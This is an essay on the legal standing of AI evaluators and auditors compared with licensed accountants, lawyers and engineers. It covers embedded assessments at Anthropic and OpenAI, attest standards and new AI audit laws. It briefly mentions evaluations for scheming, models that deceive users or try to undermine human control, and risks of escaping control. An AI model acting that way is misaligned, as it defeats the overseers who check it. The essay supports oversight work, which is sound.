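# The legal status of third-party AI evaluators and auditors compared with licensed professions

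## What AI assurance bodies do and what a license is

Third-party AI assurance is the testing, auditing or certifying of an AI system, or of the organization behind it, by a body that neither built the system nor uses it. These bodies issue reports, scores, certificates and statements, collectively called assurance material. Buyers use this material to decide which systems to trust, and developers and governments use it to judge how dangerous a new model is. Most of these bodies hold no license for this work, so no public authority checked their competence before they began, and none can bar them from practicing. By contrast, an accountant cannot lawfully sign the audit of a public company without a license, and the authority that granted the license can revoke it.

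AI assurance is a young industry, but it is no longer tiny. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the British market at more than 524 companies and about £1.01 billion in 2024, though firms that assess other people's systems make up a fairly small part of it. In the United States, some demand now comes through the White House. Stan (2026) reported on December 6, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that leading developers had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

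### Four kinds of assessment

Much of the work is testing what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, publishes a well-known measure called the time horizon. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the model the same tasks. They then fit a curve of the model's success rate against the time each task took a person. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows a 50 percent success rate. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, it was a little over two hours, and later models have scored far higher. METR's measurement was one of several outside tests that OpenAI coordinated for GPT-5. Others covered hacking, planning laboratory work, and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo Research, which specializes in evaluating scheming, ran a similar assessment of OpenAI's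 GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and compared it with earlier models and pre-release versions.

Auditing a company against its own safety framework is different because the auditor examines an argument. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes Risk Reports in which it argues how much danger its models pose. METR reviews the argument and the evidence and reports where it agrees. In its review of the February 2026 report's section on automated research, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied on a survey about use of the model, and METR objected to its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and to a summary that counted a missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded by evidence from outside the report, including its own tests. In the next round, METR's *Review of the "Risks from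 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold.

This is about as close as the field comes to an audit, but it still falls short of one. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules written by someone else, whereas METR relied on Anthropic's threshold and its own judgment of what counts as good evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Cotra argues that companies do not make standardized claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control.

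Certification of a management system avoids that difficulty because it does not involve testing the model. The usual standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It requires an organization to have an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and a process for correcting problems. Auditors from a certification body read the documents, interview staff and sample records. If they are satisfied, the body issues a certificate, normally for three years with yearly checks. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received such a certificate from Schellman, an American firm with a licensed accounting arm. The certificate's standing depends on Schellman's separate accreditation as a certification body, not on the accounting license. The standard covers how a company manages AI and sets no pass mark for a model's behavior, so a certified company can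 still release a model that deceives its users.

Bias audits rely on measurement, usually of a simple ratio. In 2020, researchers at Northeastern University in Boston audited pymetrics, a company whose online games score job applicants, to find out whether its software checked its models against the four-fifths rule. Under this guideline from US employment regulators, no group's selection rate should fall below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If 40 percent of men pass and 30 percent of women do, the ratio is 0.75 and the model fails. The researchers found that the check broadly worked. pymetrics paid for the audit, and some of its staff co-wrote the published account. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but they do not co-write the audit report. The British Standards Institution sells testing of algorithms, models and datasets as a regular service, and its bias tests rely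 on a technical standard, ISO/IEC 24027, to keep measurements consistent.

AI assurance providers include nonprofits, such as METR and Transluce, and companies, such as Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The large accounting firms sell AI assurance alongside their financial audits, and the consultancy Accenture entered the field in September 2026 through its AI business, Faculty. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. According to the same announcement, there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for paying them. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for a common fund that developers would pay into, on the grounds that philanthropy, which has filled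 the gap so far, is unpredictable and too small.

### A status that rests on contract

METR's position at Anthropic shows how much access an assessor can get without any public status. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, so outsiders should see the material and report their conclusions. It wants evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and to be independent, which rules out, among other things, owning equity in the company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, six METR staff received equipment, workspace and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings without an Anthropic veto,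 but Anthropic can require redactions within categories fixed beforehand and decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers move faster, which may well be true. METR could still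 state its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

The terms can also change from one month to the next, because they depend entirely on the contract. On October 20, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a section of the August report for METR under an older agreement, which gave Anthropic the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. Sixteen days later METR published its review of the same report's automated-research section, under terms that let Anthropic redact only non-public information.

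OpenAI followed with its own agreements in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected internal evaluations. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce warns that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

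Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). In exchange, Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limited its work, which Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential to the deal. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, which to Mowshowitz looks a lot like contract work.

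Anthropic has compared its arrangement with resident bank examiners, the government supervisors who work inside large banks. The daily routine is similar, with a desk in the building, access to internal documents and conversations with staff, but a bank examiner enters under a statute and the bank cannot end the visit. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a harsh critique, centers on this difference and argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic could not revoke. Gyges adds that the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to recuse itself, because some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR itself had disclosed. A month after the critique, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings. That answers part of the complaint but not the point about revocation, because a promise in a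 contract lasts only as long as the contract.

Developers also choose whether to take part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and opened their most capable internal models to it, but METR could not have compelled any developer to take part. The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), describes outside assessment as something to use "where appropriate".

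### What makes a profession licensed

A license is permission from a public authority to do something that would be unlawful without it. The authority grants it after checking the applicant's fitness or competence. Licensed professions usually have several other features as well, though not every profession has all of them.

The core of a license is a reserved activity, which only license holders may perform. In US accountancy law, only licensed accountants may perform attest engagements, which are audits, examinations, reviews and similar engagements under professional standards. The reserved activities can be a small part of a profession's work. English law reserves a short list of legal activities, such as conducting litigation, but lets anyone give ordinary legal advice for money. A protected title is separate from a reserved activity. In the United Kingdom, only a registered person may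 practice under the title "architect", but anyone may design a building.

Licensing also sets conditions on the people who practice. An American accountant must complete the required education, pass a uniform examination and gain a period of experience before a state board grants the license. The accountant must then follow a code of conduct with rules on competence, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The board can suspend or revoke the license of someone who breaks the code, even if the client is satisfied.

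Licensed professionals owe duties to people who do not pay them, and protecting those people is much of the purpose of licensing. A lawyer may not mislead the court to help a client. Engineers' codes put public safety ahead of the employer's wishes. In 1984, the US Supreme Court described the independent auditor as a "public watchdog" who owes allegiance to creditors, shareholders and investors, even though the audited company pays the bill.

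In most places anyone may assess an AI system and call themselves an AI auditor. Even where the law requires an audit, the auditor may not need a license: New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools by an independent auditor, but it does not license auditors. In 2025 the UK government found that certifications for AI assurance existed but that their quality was hard to judge, and that no organization accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issued any of them. Codes of conduct are beginning to appear. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) borrows from auditing in other high-stakes industries, and Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, the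 United Kingdom and the European Union, has issued a best-practice document for evaluators. Evaluators who ignore all three may lose clients and reputation, but they have no license that could be revoked.

The contrast between AI evaluators and licensed professionals is less stark in their duties to outsiders. METR and Transluce write for the public and fought for the right to do so. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* relays a Reuters report that both developers had pressed for control over what evaluators publish. These evaluators behave in some respects as a licensed professional must, but they do so because of their missions and the terms they negotiated, and another assessor could lawfully agree to keep everything secret.

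AI assessment may not be ready for a license, because an entry examination needs a settled body of practice and there is little to draw on. NIST, the US standards institute, proposed a standard for AI testing that would remain a general framework because the methods are changing so quickly. The UK government is planning a profession but thought it premature to set up a regulated body at once, while some American legislators have already proposed licenses. Rules of conduct depend less on settled methods. A rule against owning shares in the company under assessment, for example, could be adopted before there is a reliable way to test models for scheming. OpenAI's protocols for its four assessors already provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

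### Five statuses, and one that is private

Several kinds of official or semi-official recognition fall between a license and no status. Registration is entry on an official list, such as California's registry of AI auditors. It may be compulsory but need not involve a check of competence. Designation is official recognition that a body meets published criteria, though others may do the same work without it. Accreditation is formal confirmation by an accreditation body that a testing, inspection or certification body is competent and impartial. Certification is a statement by a certifying body that a product, a management system or a person meets a standard. Accreditation and certification are often used together, with an accreditation body examining the certifier that examines the AI company.

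The last row of the table adds the private access agreement, which is what METR has at Anthropic.

| Status | Who grants it | Is the work unlawful without it? | Does anyone check competence? | Who can take it away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License | A public authority, or a professional body with legal powers | Yes | Yes, or fitness more broadly | The licensing authority |
| Registration | The keeper of an official list | Only if the law makes entry compulsory | Not necessarily | The keeper of the list |
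| Designation | A public authority applying published criteria | No | Yes, as far as the criteria require | The designating authority |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body, such as UKAS | Usually not, unless a particular law demands it | Yes, and impartiality too | The accreditation body |
| Certification | A certifying body, often private | Usually not | For a person, yes; for a product or management system, the check is against the standard | The certifying body |
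| Access agreement | The AI developer | No, but the assessor cannot get in without it | As the developer sees fit | The developer, within the terms of the contract |

The labels are unreliable in practice, so the columns are a better guide. British dentists "register", but practicing dentistry without registration is a crime and the regulator checks qualifications, so their registration is effectively a license. Many private certificates have official-looking seals but no legal effect.

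### Four questions to ask of any document

The same questions apply to an evaluator's report, an ISO certificate, a bias score and an accountant's audit opinion, but the answers differ considerably.

1. Who may issue it? Only a licensed accountant may sign an American audit opinion. Anyone whom Anthropic admits to the building, and for that matter anyone outside it, may publish an assessment of Claude.
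2. Under which standard? An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate refers to a public text that a reader can buy and compare with the company's conduct. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace rests on methods that METR chose and explains in its own report.
3. Who answers for it? A licensed professional answers to a regulator as well as to the client. An unlicensed evaluator answers for its report under its contract and the general law, and the developer still answers for the model. Anthropic said as much when it took on Accenture: the safety of its models remains its own responsibility.
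4. Who may rely on it? Anybody can read METR's assessments, and a bank might well do so before it buys access to Claude. Being free to read a report does not give the bank a right to compensation if the report is wrong, or excuse it from making checks of its own.

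## Technical findings and licensed professional opinions

A professional opinion is a conclusion that a licensed person signs under a professional standard, and a disciplinary body can hold that person accountable for it. A technical finding does not make anyone accountable in this way. METR's measurement of the tasks GPT-5 could complete may well rest on better evidence than many audit opinions, but no board can suspend the researchers who made it.

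An evaluator and an accountant can run the same test and get the same number, but whether someone needs a license to issue the resulting report depends mostly on its wording and the standard it cites. Accountancy is the clearest example because American statutes specify which reports only accountants may issue.

### The reports reserved to American accountants

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's membership body, and the National Association of State Boards of Accountancy (NASBA), which represents its regulators, jointly publish the *Uniform Accountancy Act*, a model statute for the states now in its ninth edition (2025). It has no legal force until a legislature adopts it, but all 55 American licensing jurisdictions have an accountancy law, and most follow the model in their main provisions.

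Under the model Act, only licensees may provide "attest" services, which are:

- an audit or other engagement under the Statements on Auditing Standards;
- a review of a financial statement under the Statements on Standards for Accounting and Review Services;
- an examination of prospective financial information, such as a forecast, under the Statements on Standards for Attestation Engagements (SSAE);
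- any engagement under the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of listed companies;
- any other examination, review or agreed-upon procedures engagement under the SSAE.

Only the last item can apply to AI, because the SSAE cover much more than financial information. Accountants use them to report on security controls and greenhouse gas figures, and could use them to report on a language model's failure rate. Any such engagement under the SSAE is an attest service, whatever its subject.

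The Act defines a "report" on an attest service as an opinion or other language that "states or implies assurance as to the reliability of the attested information". The definition also requires a statement or implication that the issuer has special knowledge or competence in accounting or auditing. A job title or the report's wording can create that implication. Even a disclaimer of opinion counts if readers conventionally take it to imply some positive assurance.

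In their commentary, AICPA and NASBA call it "a point of fundamental significance" that this definition depends on the assertion rather than the work behind it. An unlicensed person may carry out every procedure an accountant would, but commits an offense by issuing a report that claims or implies that its author followed the accountants' standards and is qualified to apply them.

An AI evaluator whose report mentions no accounting standard has a good argument that accountancy law does not apply to tests of chatbots, since the Act's stated purpose is to make financial and business information reliable. The argument is weak if the report cites the SSAE, because the definition covers SSAE engagements regardless of subject.

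Knowingly breaking the rule is a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in prison, and a single report is enough for a conviction. Licensees face different sanctions. Besides suspending or revoking a license, a state board can fine a licensee or restrict their practice for gross negligence or a breach of professional standards. It can also review a licensee's published work at random, without a complaint. AI evaluators face no such random review, though other researchers do criticize their work.

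Until 2014 the model Act covered only one kind of SSAE engagement, the examination of prospective financial information. AICPA and NASBA's *Exposure Draft of Uniform Accountancy Act* (2013) explained why the two bodies wanted it to cover more. Clients were increasingly asking accountants to report on things other than past accounts, and some unlicensed competitors had begun to offer the same service. Some of them used the accountants' own standards, which made them look equally qualified. The letter introducing the seventh edition, AICPA and NASBA's *Uniform Accountancy Act* (2014), added that some of these competitors read the old text as allowing them to use SSAE language. Unlicensed competitors did not need an accountant's education or experience, and no board oversaw them, yet clients and the public relied on such reports.

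The AICPA's account of the motive deserves some caution, because it had its members to protect as well as the public. But the restriction is narrow, since competitors may still sell the services and lose only the right to cite the profession's standards and benefit from the quality those standards imply. It therefore has very little effect on an AI evaluator who never wanted to cite them.

Maine adopted the wider definition in 2015. Its *§12201. Definitions* lists SSAE examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures among attest services, and *§12275. Unlawful acts* forbids anyone without a license from issuing a report on any attest service. Public officials acting in the course of their duties are exempt, so a government testing institute could publish such reports without an accountant's license.

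Maine also bars unlicensed people from using a title that contains "auditor" together with language that implies "special competence as an auditor". Read literally, this might cover a consultant who signs a bias report as "independent AI auditor". But the statute does not define "auditor", and a court would probably take it to mean a financial auditor because the rule is in a chapter on public accountancy. Some companies avoid the risk by choosing other words. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, a maker of accounting software, warns that "assurance" is often a regulated term and says Caseware calls its document an "evaluation report".

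Some states supply wording that unlicensed people can safely use when they prepare a company's financial statements. In Iowa, they may use a set text stating that the preparer has not audited, reviewed or compiled the statements and gives no assurance on them (Iowa Legislature, 2024).

### One test result in four reports

The SSAE provide for three levels of service. An examination gives reasonable assurance, a review gives limited assurance, and agreed-upon procedures give no assurance. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries outside the United States use, defines reasonable and limited assurance in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). This standard covers assurance on anything other than historical financial information.

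Both definitions depend on "engagement risk", the risk that the practitioner reaches the wrong conclusion when the information is materially misstated. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must reduce this risk to an acceptably low level and then give a positive opinion. Reducing the risk usually means understanding the organization's internal controls and testing the ones that the conclusion relies on. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less, perhaps questioning staff instead of testing controls. The practitioner then states only whether anything has come to light that suggests a material misstatement, and must warn readers in the report that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

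In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner carries out steps agreed in advance with the client and reports the results without drawing a conclusion. The IAASB does not treat this as assurance, but American accountancy law lets only licensees do this work under the SSAE, so a report can require a license even if it contains no opinion.

Suppose a developer states that its model complies with fewer than 1 percent of dangerous requests of a defined kind. An assessor draws 1,000 such requests at random, and the model fails on three. The assessor could report that result in any of these ways:

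| Type of report | Possible wording | US accountant's license needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the developer's statement that the model fails on fewer than 1 percent of these requests is correct in all material respects." | Yes, if issued under the SSAE |
| Limited assurance | "Nothing in our work has led us to believe that the developer's statement is materially wrong." | Yes, if issued under the SSAE |
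| Agreed-upon procedures | "We submitted the 1,000 requests in the annex and counted the answers that met the agreed definition of a failure. There were three. We express no conclusion." | Yes, if issued under the SSAE |
| Technical report | "The model failed on 3 of 1,000 requests (0.3 percent; 95 percent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.87 percent). All three involved role-play, and we expect a determined attacker to do better." | No |

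The technical report is the most informative of the four. The upper limit of its confidence interval is 0.87 percent, so the sample supports the developer's claim of a rate below 1 percent. If the developer had claimed a rate below 0.5 percent, the same three failures would not have justified a positive opinion. Someone who read only the opinion would not see how narrow the margin was, but would get a clear answer from a professional who can lose a license over it.

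Unlike the technical report, the opinion also needs criteria that somebody has settled beforehand. Here the developer supplied a threshold and a definition of failure, neither of which the SSAE would have supplied. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* explains that the standards have a common foundation, a layer for each level of service and a layer for particular subjects. Those subjects include forecasts, compliance with specified requirements and controls at service companies, but not AI. The new sections that the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed in February 2026 deal with sustainability and would apply to engagements beginning on or after June 15, 2029. An accountant who examines an AI system therefore works from the general sections and has to find the criteria elsewhere.

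### An international standard open to outsiders

ISAE 3000 is open to people who are not accountants. The IAASB wrote it with accountants in mind but allows any "competent practitioner" to claim compliance, on conditions that a small evaluator would find demanding:

- The practitioner must follow the international code of ethics for accountants, including its independence rules, or other requirements at least as strict.
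- The practitioner's firm must run a quality system at least as strict as the one required of accounting firms. The 2013 text refers to a standard called ISQC 1, which the IAASB (2022) has since replaced with ISQM 1.
- The person in charge must have skills in assurance, gained through extensive training and practice, and must know enough about the subject to accept responsibility for the conclusion.
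- A non-accountant's report must name the ethical and quality requirements that the practitioner applied in place of the accountants' rules.

The criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the report's intended users must have access to them. The practitioner must also decline the engagement if the client limits its scope so severely that no conclusion would be possible, unless the law requires the work. This rule would cause problems for some AI evaluators, because developers choose what to show them.

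The independence condition is probably the easiest to meet. IAASB and IESBA's *Sustainability Assurance FAQs* (2025) encourage non-accountants who do certain sustainability work to apply Part 4B of the IESBA's ethics code. Part 4B covers assurance engagements generally, so an AI assessor could presumably adopt it too.

Practitioners do not need anyone's approval to claim compliance with ISAE 3000, and the IAASB cannot discipline those who claim it falsely. A non-accountant's ISAE 3000 report therefore follows a professional standard but is backed by neither a license nor a disciplinary body, so it is not a professional opinion in the full sense.

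In the United States, the model Act's definition of "attest" names the American standards but does not mention ISAE 3000. On a plain reading, an unlicensed firm in Maine could therefore issue an ISAE 3000 report on an AI system. But the Act's commentary is also meant to stop unlicensed people from using language "deceptively similar" to the accountants' standard wording, and an ISAE 3000 opinion is worded much like an SSAE opinion. A state board might object, and the outcome is hard to predict.

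### The accountants' claim to AI, and the doubt about their skills

The accounting bodies want this work. In July 2025 the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart published a joint paper on AI assurance. According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, the two bodies object that people apply the word "assurance" to many kinds of service, some from technology consultancies that may not follow comparable standards. They propose keeping the term for engagements in which a practitioner gathers sufficient evidence, considers risk and materiality, and expresses a conclusion. In CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), the paper's co-author Melissa Robertson argues that accountants already have the standards, oversight and objectivity the work demands, but acknowledges that many firms are still exploring the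 service.

One objection is that accountants lack the technical skill. A person could complete any of the model Act's three routes to a license, all of which are based on accounting, without learning how to test a language model. The license shows competence in accounting, which may not be the skill needed to evaluate AI systems.

The accounting profession relies on teamwork to supply technical expertise. The joint paper accepts that an accountant may need to bring in data scientists or AI engineers, and the Journal of Accountancy article notes that accountants must have the relevant expertise on their teams. Under ISAE 3000, however, the practitioner must understand the expert's field well enough to judge the work, and may not suggest that the expert's involvement reduces the practitioner's own responsibility. The IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on outside experts for assurance engagements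 that begin on or after December 15, 2026. Despite these rules, an accountant who cannot tell a good test for scheming from a poor one will end up relying on the engineer's judgment.

How much technical expertise an auditor needs depends on the engagement. A good auditor with no AI training could have caught the flaws that METR found in Anthropic's staff survey, but judging whether a model can automate research requires AI expertise. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA expects tests of how a system functions to happen mostly at developers, while engagements at companies that use AI may focus on governance. Accountants are much better suited to the governance work. California's scheme for AI auditors gives accountants a special track, but that does not give them the technical skills they lack.

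### Where law and engineering draw their lines

The work reserved for lawyers varies far more from place to place. In most of the United States, giving legal advice counts as practicing law, and doing so without a license is an offense. Maine Legislature's *§1926. Prohibited acts*, for example, provides that a notary's commission does not authorize its holder to "give legal advice or otherwise practice law". Advice usually counts as legal advice when it applies the law to a particular person's situation. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed a layman to go on selling a book about avoiding probate because it addressed the public rather than an individual client. The same court had applied the licensing requirement to advice on foreign law in 1957, when it ruled against a Mexican lawyer who advised New Yorkers on Mexican divorces without a New York license.

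Germany is much stricter than England, where anyone may give ordinary legal advice. The German Legal Services Act restricts any service that requires a legal assessment of someone else's individual case, but it permits legal work that naturally accompanies another occupation. For example, an architect can tell a client what the building rules allow.

Engineering statutes often define the profession broadly. Ontario's definition includes evaluating, advising and reporting, where the work requires engineering principles and concerns the safeguarding of life, health, property or the public welfare. A safety evaluation of an AI system that controls a power station could fit this definition. In practice, licensing has had little effect on software work. The American council that runs the engineering licensing exams dropped its software engineering exam in 2019 for lack of candidates.

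Free-speech law can also limit American engineering boards. Oregon's board fined Mats Järlström, who had no license, $500 after he published a mathematical critique of traffic-light timing and used the word "engineer". A federal court later ruled that he could use the title and keep discussing traffic lights in public. An evaluator who publishes criticism of an AI system would have a similar defense, but a paid report that certifies a system as safe might not get the same protection.

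### Three sentences an evaluator might write

An unlicensed evaluator can almost always safely write "The model failed 3 of 1,000 cases," because the sentence applies no law and offers no assurance beyond the count. It is nearly certain that, in Maine and any other state that follows the model Act, the sentence becomes part of a reserved activity only if it appears in an agreed-upon procedures report under the SSAE. In England anyone may write it. The law in Ontario is a little less clear when the model controls something dangerous, since the evaluation as a whole might then count as engineering, but a bare count of failures is unlikely to lead to enforcement.

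"The system complies with the EU AI Act" is a legal conclusion about a particular system, and whether a non-lawyer may write it depends on the jurisdiction. In England, there is little doubt that anyone may lawfully write it. In Germany, it probably counts as a legal service. An assessor who includes it in a long technical evaluation has a fair chance of relying on the exception for side services, but a firm that sells only compliance verdicts has a poor one. In New York, a paid verdict for one client could amount to unauthorized practice of law, though a report addressed to the general public probably would not. The New York answer is the least certain of the three because compliance consultants give such opinions every day and seem to meet little resistance.

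Licensed accountants who report on compliance under the Statements on Standards for Attestation Engagements (SSAE) state that their work is not a legal determination. An AI evaluator can avoid most of the difficulty of claiming legal compliance by writing instead that the developer's file contains each document listed in a named annex of the EU AI Act, which anyone can check. Neither the compliance claim nor the statement about documents has the effect of an official certificate, which only a notified body can issue for some high-risk systems.

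The sentence "In our opinion the controls are effective" comes closest to work reserved for accountants. If it is the conclusion of an SSAE examination, almost certainly only a licensed accountant may issue it in Maine or in another state with the same definition. An AI laboratory can probably lawfully write it in those states about its own tests of another company's safety filters, if it cites no accounting standard. No profession has exclusive use of the words "in our opinion", and the model Act's ban on using accountants' customary phrases covers statements about a person's or organization's "financial affairs". This is less certain if the laboratory calls itself an auditor, and much less certain if the controls govern an AI system that keeps a company's books.

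In England anyone may give an opinion that controls work, because the law restricts who may carry out the statutory audit of accounts but not who may give opinions on controls in general. Ontario could again be the exception if the controls protect life, since an opinion that they work resembles an engineer's judgment far more than a count of failures does. There, and in American states with similar statutes, an unlicensed evaluator would be safer listing the controls, describing how each one was attacked and reporting how often it held.

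## AI audits and statutory financial audits

A statutory audit is a legally required audit of financial statements, and only an approved auditor may carry it out. Since 2021, New York City, the European Union and Illinois have each passed a law requiring an "audit" of AI systems, algorithms or their developers. Many of the rules that make financial auditors accountable do not apply to these audits.

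### What makes an audit statutory

Legislation requires statutory financial audits, so a company cannot decline one because of cost or inconvenience. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires every company to obtain an audit unless it is exempt, and most exempt companies are small. American securities law requires listed companies to file audited accounts every year.

The law also restricts who may perform statutory audits. In the United States, only a firm registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) may issue the audit report on a listed company, and its accountants also need state licenses. The PCAOB can refuse an application, so its registration works like a license. A British auditor must belong to a recognized supervisory body, such as the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, and acting as an auditor while ineligible is an offense. The EU's Audit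 Directive allows only people and firms that a member state has approved to carry out statutory audits. Individuals must first pass an examination and complete at least three years of practical training.

In a statutory financial audit, binding accounting standards govern how the company draws up its accounts, and binding auditing standards govern how the auditor checks them. According to *Financial assurance*, by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, private bodies and the federal government develop both sets together, under federal oversight. AI has no real counterpart to the accounting standards.

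Public bodies oversee financial auditors. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) oversees British auditors, and the Audit Directive requires each EU member state to run a similar system.

The law specifies what a statutory auditor must give an opinion on. A British auditor must state whether the accounts give a "true and fair view" and comply with company law, and the individual in charge of the audit signs the report by name. An auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence must qualify the opinion or disclaim it.

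In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the campaign group Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to act like the big accounting firms, whose reputations depend on the audits they sign. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But Andersen's valuable reputation did not stop it from approving them. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), because it no longer trusted reputation to keep auditors honest.

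The table compares a listed company's statutory audit with the audits that the three newer laws require.

| | Statutory audit | Illinois SB 315 | New York City Local Law 144 | EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs one? | Listed companies and many others | The largest AI developers | Employers that use certain hiring tools | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users |
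| Who may perform it? | Approved auditors only | Any third party that meets general tests | Any independent auditor | Any organization that meets more detailed tests |
| Which standards apply? | Binding national or PCAOB standards | "Generally accepted" standards that the Act does not name | Formulas in the city's rules | A European Commission regulation on method |
| Does a public body supervise the auditor? | Yes | No | No | No dedicated body |
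| What is the conclusion? | A prescribed opinion | Whether the developer "substantially complied" | Ratios, with no opinion | Positive, positive with comments, or negative |

### Illinois SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law made Illinois the first state to mandate independent safety audits in frontier AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California and New York generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies independent verification as the Illinois law's significant addition. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

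The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a "large frontier developer" to hire an auditor every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies, if that is later. A company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

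The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act, which requires it to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain incidents count, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised or escaping control. The framework must explain how the developer sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, protects its model weights and manages the models it uses internally. Section 10 also requires the developer to publish a report with each new model and regularly send summaries of internal risk to the state's emergency management agency.

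The NYU Stern Center calls this audit relatively modest because the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether the safeguards are adequate. That is mostly right, but Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who takes the text literally needs some view of how dangerous the models are to confirm compliance with that rule. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith may let cautious auditors avoid making that judgment. The audit does not cover incident reporting to the state or most whistleblower protections, which are in other sections.

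The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience in employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A firm could therefore qualify through its experience in hiring experts. No one on the team, including the lead auditor who signs the report, needs a particular qualification, and no official approves the auditor beforehand. In practice, the developer decides whether the auditor is competent, at the risk that the Attorney General later disagrees.

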